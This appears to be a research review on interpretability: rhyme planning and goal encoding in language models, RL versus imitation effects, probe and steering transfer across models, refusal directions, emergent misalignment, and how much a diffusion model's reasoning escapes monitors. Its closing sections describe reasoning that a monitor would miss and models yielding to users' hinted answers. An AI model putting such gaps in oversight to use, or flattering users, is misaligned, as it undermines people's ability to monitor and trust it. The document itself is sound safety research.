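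In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found these features with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates a model's feed-forward layers with readable features. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) and *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describe the experiment and test other models.

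Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for another word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.

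Haiku had gone through post-training as well as pretraining, so this result cannot show that prediction alone is enough. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all in both a base version, which has had only pretraining, and an instruction-tuned version. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they computed the difference between the average activations at the end of lines with one sound and at the end of lines with the other. They then added this difference to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed without steering.

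Steering on the last word of the first line is weak evidence of a plan, because it might only change which word the model appears to have read. A second test by Maar and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave each model only the second lines it had written, with the last word removed, and had it supply a new last word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the unfinished line already made that rhyme more likely. Steered lines favoured the new rhyme about as strongly. In two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering also worked well at the line break, in both the base and tuned versions. The base versions were trained only on prediction, so prediction alone can produce a plan at the same place as in Haiku.

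Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in the Qwen-3 models. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it, but those new words made the new rhyme no more likely than the model's original words did. This need not contradict Maar's result, because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place during their test, and its rhyme information may hide a weaker influence from the words leading up to the rhyme.

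Their evidence for planning over shorter distances is firmer. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Features for "accountant" were already active at that point, and disabling them made the correct "an" less likely. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right consistently. Smaller models had some of the same features, and amplifying those features improved the models' answers.

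Size may also explain why Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin replaced all of a model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that rhymed differently. This moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition on Anthropic's finding, not a refutation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports the size explanation, reporting that probes find rhyme information at the line break more readily in larger models. Small models may retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they need it.

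| System | Encoding | Steering | Evaluation | Retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Future moves and pushes | Strong | Removes blocked routes and keeps the strongest | Works for any layout of targets; no test of a different aim |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Candidate rhyme words, in about half of the poems | The rhyme and the words before it | Two candidates active, but no evidence of how one wins | New last word in 70% of cases |
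| Models tested by Maar and colleagues | Rhyme sound | The rhyme and the words before it | Not tested | New rhyme about as often as normal rhyming, in most models |
| Qwen-3 on couplets | Rhyme sound | The rhyme and the words before it, but those words did not make the new rhyme more likely | Not tested | New rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models |

The agent and the language models differ mainly in evaluation, but researchers have not looked for evaluation equally hard in both. The Sokoban network's layout matches the board, which makes competition between routes easy to follow. Language models also have some form of competition between plans. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found cases in which Gemma-2-2B chose wrongly between several plans while writing code. The same model solved other tasks without planning, and there was no clear rule for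 when it planned.

### Predicting an agent and being one

A sceptic can accept the evidence on rhymes and still deny that a predictor has goals. A language model could represent the aims of the people whose text it continues without having aims of its own, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting anyone dead. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) notes this argument from earlier critics, who warn against treating the behaviour of a model trained to mimic human language as evidence of true intentions.

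The training objective partly supports the argument. In pretraining, the model's predictions have no effect on the text that follows. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an". The wrong prediction raises the loss at that token, but the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Training can still favor preparing for later tokens (pre-caching), but it doesn't favor bringing about any particular outcome.

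The reply is that predicting the text of people with goals requires information about those goals. Write g for a possible goal of the writer. A good prediction then averages over the goals that fit the text so far:

p(next word | text) = Σ (over g) p(g | text) · p(next word | g, text)

Suppose a traveller in a story is heading for the airport with probability 0.8 and the station with probability 0.2. At a junction, a traveller to the airport turns left 90% of the time, and a traveller to the station 10% of the time. The probability of "left" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. A model that doesn't track the destination cannot predict the turn well, so the loss favours encoding the destination.

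In the same example, a predictor and an agent would respond differently to a wrong turn. If the next word is "right", the predictor lowers the probability that the traveller wants the airport from 0.8 to about 0.31, because it treats the turn as evidence about the goal. An agent trying to reach the airport would keep its goal and look for a way back. None of the four criteria captures this persistence, but experiments could measure it by forcing a wrong step and checking whether the encoded target changes or the system recovers.

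The distinction is less sharp when a model writes its own text. If it writes "left", the probability that the goal is the airport rises to 0.97, and each later step that fits this goal makes it more certain. A predictor that continues from its own output will tend to settle on one goal in each text and pursue it, although it may settle on a different one next time.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* found a mechanism that could support this in models writing multi-step programs. Certain attention heads encode the current sub-goal, and the model moves on to the next one after completing it. Transferring the encoding can trigger the same sub-goal in another programming language, where it requires different tokens, so the heads encode more than the next few tokens. A lightweight probe can use the heads' output to describe the upcoming sub-goal in words. These results meet the encoding and steering criteria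 and partly meet the retargeting criterion. They do not settle whether the goal belongs to the model or to a programmer whose code the model is predicting.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model navigating a grid. Nonlinear probes could read from the model's activations a coarse map, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and plans several steps long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations carried less information about the layout and more about the immediate next action. These results are stronger evidence that the model encodes the map and plans than that it uses them to choose actions, because a model may not use everything that a probe can read.

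### What post-training adds

Instruction tuning seems to strengthen planning already present in the base model. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in tuned models than in their base versions. The study of Gemma-2-2B found planning in both versions and suggests that tuning may help the model choose between competing plans. Neither result isolates the effect of reward, since instruction tuning can include imitation of example answers, reinforcement learning or both.

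Imitation and reinforcement learning are more similar than they sound. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, express both in one formula. For a question q and an answer o with T tokens,

update = average of [ (1/T) · Σₜ wₜ · ∇ log p(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the network's weights that would make the token more probable, and wₜ sets how strongly to apply it. In imitation, the answers come from a fixed collection and wₜ is always 1, whereas in online reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself and wₜ depends on the reward. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so a common method makes wₜ proportional to 0.75 for the correct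 answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared their effects on features. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, and did this for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. A crosscoder then learned one set of features for the base model and a trained copy. If d is a feature's direction in each model, the score

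‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally, near 1 for a feature found only after training, and near 0 for one that training erased. Most features scored about 0.5 under both methods. But imitation produced many features above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme.

The 50 most distinctive features in the imitation model appeared early in training and mostly stayed the same, while those in the reinforcement learning model kept changing until near the end. Imitation also reduced performance outside mathematics far more than reinforcement learning did. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 before training, 30.1 after imitation and 76.1 after reinforcement learning.

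Both models started from the same base model and trained on the same questions, but the imitation model learned from a stronger teacher model's reasoning, while the reward-trained model learned from its own attempts. Many of the new features may therefore encode the teacher's way of writing. Training a third copy of the base model to imitate its own correct answers would help separate the effect of the text's source from the effect of reward.

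Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to control success on other tasks. Amplifying them in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of the answers tested. But the base models had got all of these questions wrong, so the score could only rise. On a question with four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and guesses randomly among the other three is right a third of the time. Amplifying random features would show how much of the gain comes from disturbing the original answer.

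Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, before and after training on science questions. They searched for the circuit of attention heads that mattered for the answers. In the original model, this circuit contained 297 of the 576 heads. About 52% of these 297 heads were still in the circuit after imitation, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model's outputs further from the original's.

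The reinforcement learning model continued from the imitation model, so the two differ in more than their training objective. The original model had also been instruction-tuned. The measured 52% overlap with the original circuit is barely above chance, because the imitation model's circuit contained 46% of all heads and a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. Imitation may have rebuilt most of the circuit, or the search may pick different heads each time. Running the search twice on the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

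Zhang and colleagues studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. They estimated how much removing each connection between a model's components would change its loss on its own answers to mathematics problems. The average size of these estimates, which they call activation intensity, usually rose after online reinforcement learning. In the Mistral pair, for instance, it rose by 13% on one dataset when they used the longest stretch of each answer. The estimates also became more varied.

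The fourth pair, which used direct preference optimization (DPO), showed no consistent rise. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without generating new ones at every step, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in the other pairs to the model's sampling of its own answers, not to the reward alone. The comparison is loose because the DPO pair comes from a different model family, and each of the other pairs compares a model with a further-trained version of itself. Higher intensity also does not imply that a model has acquired a goal.

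*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the most detailed study of a single circuit, examined why models give up correct answers when the prompt hints at a wrong one, as in "I think the answer is B". In three models, eight attention heads accounted for most of the changed answers. Restoring these heads' outputs to what they had been without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changes, while doing the same for random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

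This circuit forms before post-training. Base models already follow hints in plain text, and copying the base model's weights for these heads into the tuned model barely changed its behaviour. Most base models cannot answer reliably in chat format, which makes the habit look as if it comes from tuning. Tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without any hints was enough to bring it out in that format. The final stage of reinforcement learning then made hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the models before and after this stage moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level.

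Following a hint does not meet the test for goal-like structure, because the attention heads respond to an option in the prompt and can do so without representing a future outcome. The study shows that reinforcement learning can substantially change behaviour by adjusting a circuit that prediction built. Gupta and colleagues limit their claim to the circuit they identified, mostly in multiple-choice tests, and post-training may build other circuits.

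### What no one has tested with matched pairs

No published study appears to have trained the same architecture on the same task both with reward and by imitation, then looked for plans in each resulting network. The Sokoban studies show that reward is sufficient to produce a planning circuit in the architecture they used, but not that it is necessary. That architecture may contribute a good deal, because it repeats the same local computation across a grid. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has a different architecture, but it too had learned from reward.

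Researchers could record the reward-trained agent's games and train a second network, with the same architecture and starting weights, to predict its moves. If path channels and extension kernels also appeared in the second network, reward would not be necessary for them. But a competent agent's games contain few mistakes, so the second network would learn little about recovering from them. To make the two networks' training data more similar, researchers could let the second network play, then train it on the moves the first agent would have made in the positions the second network reached.

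Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a language model may face more pressure to plan if it is exposed to the consequences of its own poor planning. Researchers could test this by running the rhyme tests on copies of one base model trained on the same self-written answers, with and without reward. So far, the rhyme tests have covered only autoregressive models. A masked diffusion model can write the rhyme first and fill in the rest of the line afterwards, so it may have less need for a hidden plan.

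## Is the internal structure that alignment work relies on universal?

Alignment researchers would like to build a tool for reading or steering one AI model and then use it on the next. A probe that detects harmful requests is more useful if it keeps working after an upgrade. The case for expecting this has four steps:

1. Capable networks converge on the same features.
2. They do so whatever their training objective.
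3. The features that alignment needs, such as truth, harm, refusal, persona and goals, are among the shared ones.
4. Tools built on today's models will therefore work on later ones.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends the universality hypothesis to networks with different objectives. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes the clearest link to alignment. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) presents it as a claim about the physical world. In most systems, only a small part of the information matters far away. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know only its temperature and pressure. According to the hypothesis, people's concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth wrote that this would "dramatically simplify" AI alignment, because very different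 systems would reliably learn concepts close to our own.

The hypothesis may not cover everything that alignment needs. Many kinds of learner benefit from representing trees, people and money, because these affect many things around them. A network could share our concept of a person without sharing our concept of treating a person well. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's research programme, also criticises the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

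### Shared world or shared data?

Critics of universality accept that today's networks resemble one another, but they attribute the resemblance to the training data. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from text that people wrote about much the same things. Common Crawl, Wikipedia and ImageNet are all samples of the human internet. Networks with similar biases towards simple solutions would represent such data similarly even if the world had no single best description. If the critics are right, alignment researchers can count on finding familiar concepts in models only while developers keep training on human data. A model trained only on simulations of galaxies might organise its knowledge around quantities that have no everyday name.

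Defenders can reply that a network trained on all these kinds of data would learn one representation that covers everything. The critics doubt this because physics has no single description that works at every scale. For example, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together, and explaining the real pattern requires concepts from both ray and wave optics. This shows that convergence on one description is not guaranteed. The argument is weaker for truth, harm and refusal, because these concepts belong to the human world, where the critics also expect models to agree.

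A more practical worry is that researchers may overestimate universality because they notice the features they recognise. Networks trained on pictures often learn edge detectors, but edges are close to the best possible way to encode a picture, so finding them in many networks is little evidence that networks also represent harm in the same way. The same networks contain neurons that respond to mixtures such as cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and these mixtures vary between networks.

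Reinforcement learning is also taking a growing share of training. For Grok 4, released in 2025, xAI used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Models pretrained on the same text learn from the same examples, but in reinforcement learning each model generates its own training data, so a chance difference early on can grow. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with slightly different personalities. In the experiments comparing reinforcement learning with imitation, reinforcement learning created and erased fewer features. But those experiments used narrow tasks and models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they cannot show what happens when reinforcement learning takes half of the computing power.

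### Moving a probe to another model

Researchers can test whether alignment tools carry over by training a probe on one model and using it on another. Copying the probe's weights directly usually fails, because the same features can lie along unrelated directions even in two training runs of the same model. Researchers first have to map the two models' activations into common coordinates.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its relation to a fixed set of anchor texts. Let g(x) be a vector that joins the model's activations for text x at every layer, and let a₁ to a_k be the anchors. The new coordinates are

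R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

Suppose a model had two dimensions and placed two anchors at 0° and 90° and a new text at 30°. The text's coordinates would be its angles to the anchors, 30° and 60°. If a second model had the same layout turned by 45°, these angles would stay the same, so a probe trained on the first model's coordinates would also work on the second's. The second model would have to process the anchors once, but the probe would need no labeled examples from it.

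In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) instead find the rotation that best matches one model's activations to another's on 600 ordinary sentences, then apply it to the probe. They test 30 source-target pairs among six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

Both projects measure success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows some of their results.

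| What the probe detects | Experiment | Trained on the same model | Moved from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe request | Alpman and Altun | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Difficulty of a maths problem | Alpman and Altun | 78.7% | 77.6% |
| Truth of a statement | Alpman and Altun | 87.3% | 82.4% |
| Model gives in to the user's opinion | Alpman and Altun | 78% | 71% |
| Unsafe response | Bakker and Louizos | 94.9% | 86.4% |
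| Maths solution will be correct | Bakker and Louizos | 81.8% | 78.0% |
| The same, moved to GPT-OSS | Bakker and Louizos | 78.5% | 52.4% |

In Alpman and Altun's tests, probes transferred well between models when they detected a property of the text the model was reading. The probes did more than recognise suspicious words. On one set of harmful requests, a transferred probe scored 95%, while two ordinary text classifiers scored 76%.

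Probes for a model's own behaviour lost more. Two models often give in to the user on different prompts, so a probe that describes the first model correctly can be wrong about the second. Alpman and Altun attribute about a third of the drop to this disagreement and the rest to a poorer match between directions.

The failure on GPT-OSS is harder to explain. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself could predict whether a maths solution would be correct, so the information was present, but probes trained on other models could not detect it. GPT-OSS processes each token with only some of its components, called experts. This may contribute to the failure, but Bakker and Louizos could not separate its effect from that of other differences between the models. Their trivia probes transferred to GPT-OSS without difficulty, so successful transfer on one task does not guarantee it on another.

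The trivia results may also exaggerate how far models share a representation of truth. The probe has to identify the correct option just before the model answers a multiple-choice question. If the model is usually right, a probe that only reads which option the model is about to choose will usually be right too, and probes for that choice move almost perfectly between models. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, probes moved from other models scored 73.1% on average, compared with 89.1% for probes trained on the same model. Most of the gap came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on this test. Probes from other models scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on it worked well.

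Neither project tried to move a probe for goals or plans. Moving a probe also helps only modestly when developers can label new examples. Alpman and Altun found that a moved probe for unsafe requests was worth no more than four labelled examples from the new model, and one for maths difficulty was worth 57. The method of training a probe may therefore transfer to new models more reliably than any particular probe.

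### Why a closer match can make a worse probe

Alpman and Altun found that maps that matched two models' activations more closely were worse at moving probes between them, the opposite of what we would expect if models converge. They compared the plain rotation with five more flexible maps, some of them neural networks. On the anchor sentences, the flexible maps had average cosine similarities of 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the rotation. But probes moved with the flexible maps scored 81% to 85%, compared with 88% for the rotation. They still scored lower after the number of anchors was increased to 20,000.

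Flexible maps try to reproduce activations with as little error as possible, so they concentrate on the directions in which activations vary most. In the simplest case, a linear map with a penalty λ on large weights keeps this share of a direction with variance v:

share kept = v / (v + λ)

With λ = 1, the map keeps 99% of a direction with variance 99 but only half of a direction with variance 1. A probe that should weight the two directions equally then gives the first about twice as much weight as the second, whereas a rotation would leave their relative weights unchanged.

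Probes can depend partly on directions in which activations vary little. In Alpman and Altun's data, the top quarter of directions contained 97% of the variation in the anchor sentences, but about 20% of the truth probe and 40% of the maths probe lay outside that quarter. This is a reason to be careful with overall similarity scores such as CKA, which depend mostly on the few directions with the most variation. Two models could have a high score and still differ in the directions that a safety monitor uses.

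A probe can also work after being moved to another model even if its direction differs from that of a probe trained there, because many directions can separate the same two groups of examples. For maths difficulty, the moved probe kept about 95% of its above-chance score, though its cosine similarity to a probe trained on the target model was only 0.13. Alpman and Altun corrected for noise and for the limited set of anchors, and still found a mismatch between models.

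Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason why transfer needs so little agreement between models. A set of linear monitors that reads ten directions cannot detect changes in the rest of the space. They remove everything the probes cannot detect and prove that what remains of the two models is the same space in different coordinates, provided that the probes on both models express the same set of concepts. They also moved safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral. These results help monitoring, but they make successful probes weaker evidence of shared mechanisms, because two models could differ greatly in everything the probes ignore.

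### Steering is harder to move than reading

Steering can affect parts of the computation that a probe never reads. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested an easy case, pairs of models from the same family but of different sizes. They trained a map from one model's activation vector h to the other's:

h′ = hP + b

P is a matrix and b is a constant shift. To test the map, they ran the early layers of one model, converted the activations and finished the computation in the other. Going from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B gave a next-token loss of 3.28, worse than either the small model alone (2.52) or the large one alone (2.36). Going from the large model to the small one raised the loss much less, to 2.73.

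The same maps can move a whole sparse autoencoder into a larger model. The moved autoencoder worked much less well than one trained there from scratch, but finishing its training took 30% to 50% less computation than starting from random weights. The models therefore had a good deal in common, but not enough for the autoencoder to work as well without further training.

Chen and colleagues transferred steering directions that make a Gemma model answer in a particular language. The results fell into two groups, with some languages transferring well and others poorly. In preliminary experiments, Alpman and Altun also tried writing transferred directions back into a model's computation. These attempts failed criteria they had set in advance, so they limited their study to reading. A company could reasonably try an old probe on a new model and check it, but it has much less reason to trust an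 old steering vector.

### One direction for refusal, or several?

Refusal seemed to have an especially simple structure when Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour. Some concerned hate speech or help with crimes, and others requests that lack necessary information or ask for something a language model cannot do.

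The direction for each category of refusal is the average activation on prompts that a model should decline minus the average on ordinary prompts. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals formed one group, and those for refusals caused by missing information or ability formed another.

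Amplifying any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, with much the same trade-off between the two. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, which might be by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting the question more gently.

Part of the similarity between the directions comes from the way Joad and colleagues calculated them. Most of the 11 directions subtract an average from the same pool of ordinary prompts. Suppose a and b are the averages for two kinds of refusal and c is the average for ordinary prompts, and that all three are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

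cos(a − c, b − c) = 1 / (√2 · √2) = 0.5

A similarity of 0.5 could therefore appear even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common. Sparse autoencoders give better evidence of a common core, because a feature counts only if it is active on the refused prompts. Joad and colleagues found a set of features that many kinds of refusal share, and others specific to a particular topic or style.

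Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The broad pattern appeared in three model families, which suggests that it is common among chat models but does not show that the families share the same individual features.

### Is there a general direction for misalignment?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets develop nearly the same direction for it, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Others have described the model as acquiring a malicious persona. If such a direction were universal, developers could monitor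 any model for it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the agreement between directions depends on which datasets researchers compare. In the Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Format explains part of the difference. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice rewritten as code had a similarity of 0.46 to the direction from the original version.

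They then tried to repair an Olmo model that gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced this rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the version fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Sharing a starting model and training objective therefore did not give the two versions a misalignment direction that worked for both.

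Li and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as generalisation from the training examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the prompts that had been closest to that average drew the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

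Models instructed to act as an evil character did not show this pattern consistently, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to 0.69. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. The result is good evidence against a switch that affects every prompt equally, but fine-tuning could still create a persona feature that becomes more active as prompts more closely resemble the training data.

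In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question another internal sign of misalignment. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn in the path of a model's weights during fine-tuning, at about the point where its behaviour changes. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, so the turn did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

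The misaligned model also seemed to recover after only about 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Their experiments cover only one base model, but they show how researchers can mistake the effect of a superficial difference between datasets for a change in a model's values.

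### A diffusion model with partly hidden reasoning

All of these experiments on probes, steering, refusal and misalignment used autoregressive models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal also corresponds to a direction in masked diffusion models, though that direction did not reliably transfer to an autoregressive model.

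The most detailed evidence on whether a safety method survives a change of objective concerns the reading of a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind released a diffusion language model called DiffusionGemma in June 2026, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* compares it with Gemma 4, an autoregressive model of the same size. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for every position i, an additional vector:

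sᵢ = Σ (over tokens v) pᵢ(v) · e(v)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability the model gives to token v at that position, and e(v) is the token's embedding. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector combines their embeddings in those proportions, but a person reading the canvas sees only one word.

To measure how much reasoning could be hidden, the paper uses opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through anything people can read. In an autoregressive model, every written token interrupts the chain. If people cannot read the vectors that DiffusionGemma passes between steps, all 48 steps form a single chain with a depth of at most 608,016, which is 28.6 times Gemma 4's 21,235. If the vectors count as readable, the depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The 608,016 figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after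 12 to 16 steps, which makes the chain about a third as long.

To test whether the vectors are readable, the researchers kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests, so it doesn't need the rest. But people may not be able to interpret these eight tokens, because in late steps the model often gives one token almost all of the probability, and many of the other seven have no obvious connection to the text.

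The results were clearer when the researchers used a stricter filter that kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Performance again stayed the same, and even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a word in the final text at most ten positions away. Most of what the model passes on therefore seems to be guesses about its final text. The rest could still carry reasoning that a monitor would miss.

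The paper also tested whether a monitor model could infer facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its answers and written reasoning, such as whether a change to the prompt had affected its thinking. The monitor performed about as well as it did with Gemma 4. This may be partly because long answers fill several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes from left to right. The researchers had to leave out several tests, either because a model hardly responded to the change in the prompt or because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

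Within a canvas, DiffusionGemma can reason in a different order from the text. After one step, it could estimate the length of its answer before it had settled on the words. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning, the model initially favoured 9, then filled in the reasoning further along and changed the answer to 8. At an earlier step, it had given similar probabilities to versions with one-digit and two-digit answers.

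Some intermediate reasoning is missing from the final text. The researchers asked the model to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that received only the final text would miss a digit that the calculation depended on.

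We can't conclude from DiffusionGemma that readable reasoning develops under every training objective, because Google DeepMind adapted it from Gemma 4's autoregressive architecture. If it also inherited Gemma's weights, as Dream inherited Qwen's, some of its readability could come from next-token training. Building its vectors from token embeddings also makes it more readable by pushing them towards recognisable words. The researchers warn that future models with a different design, or with much more outcome-based reinforcement learning, may be far harder to read.
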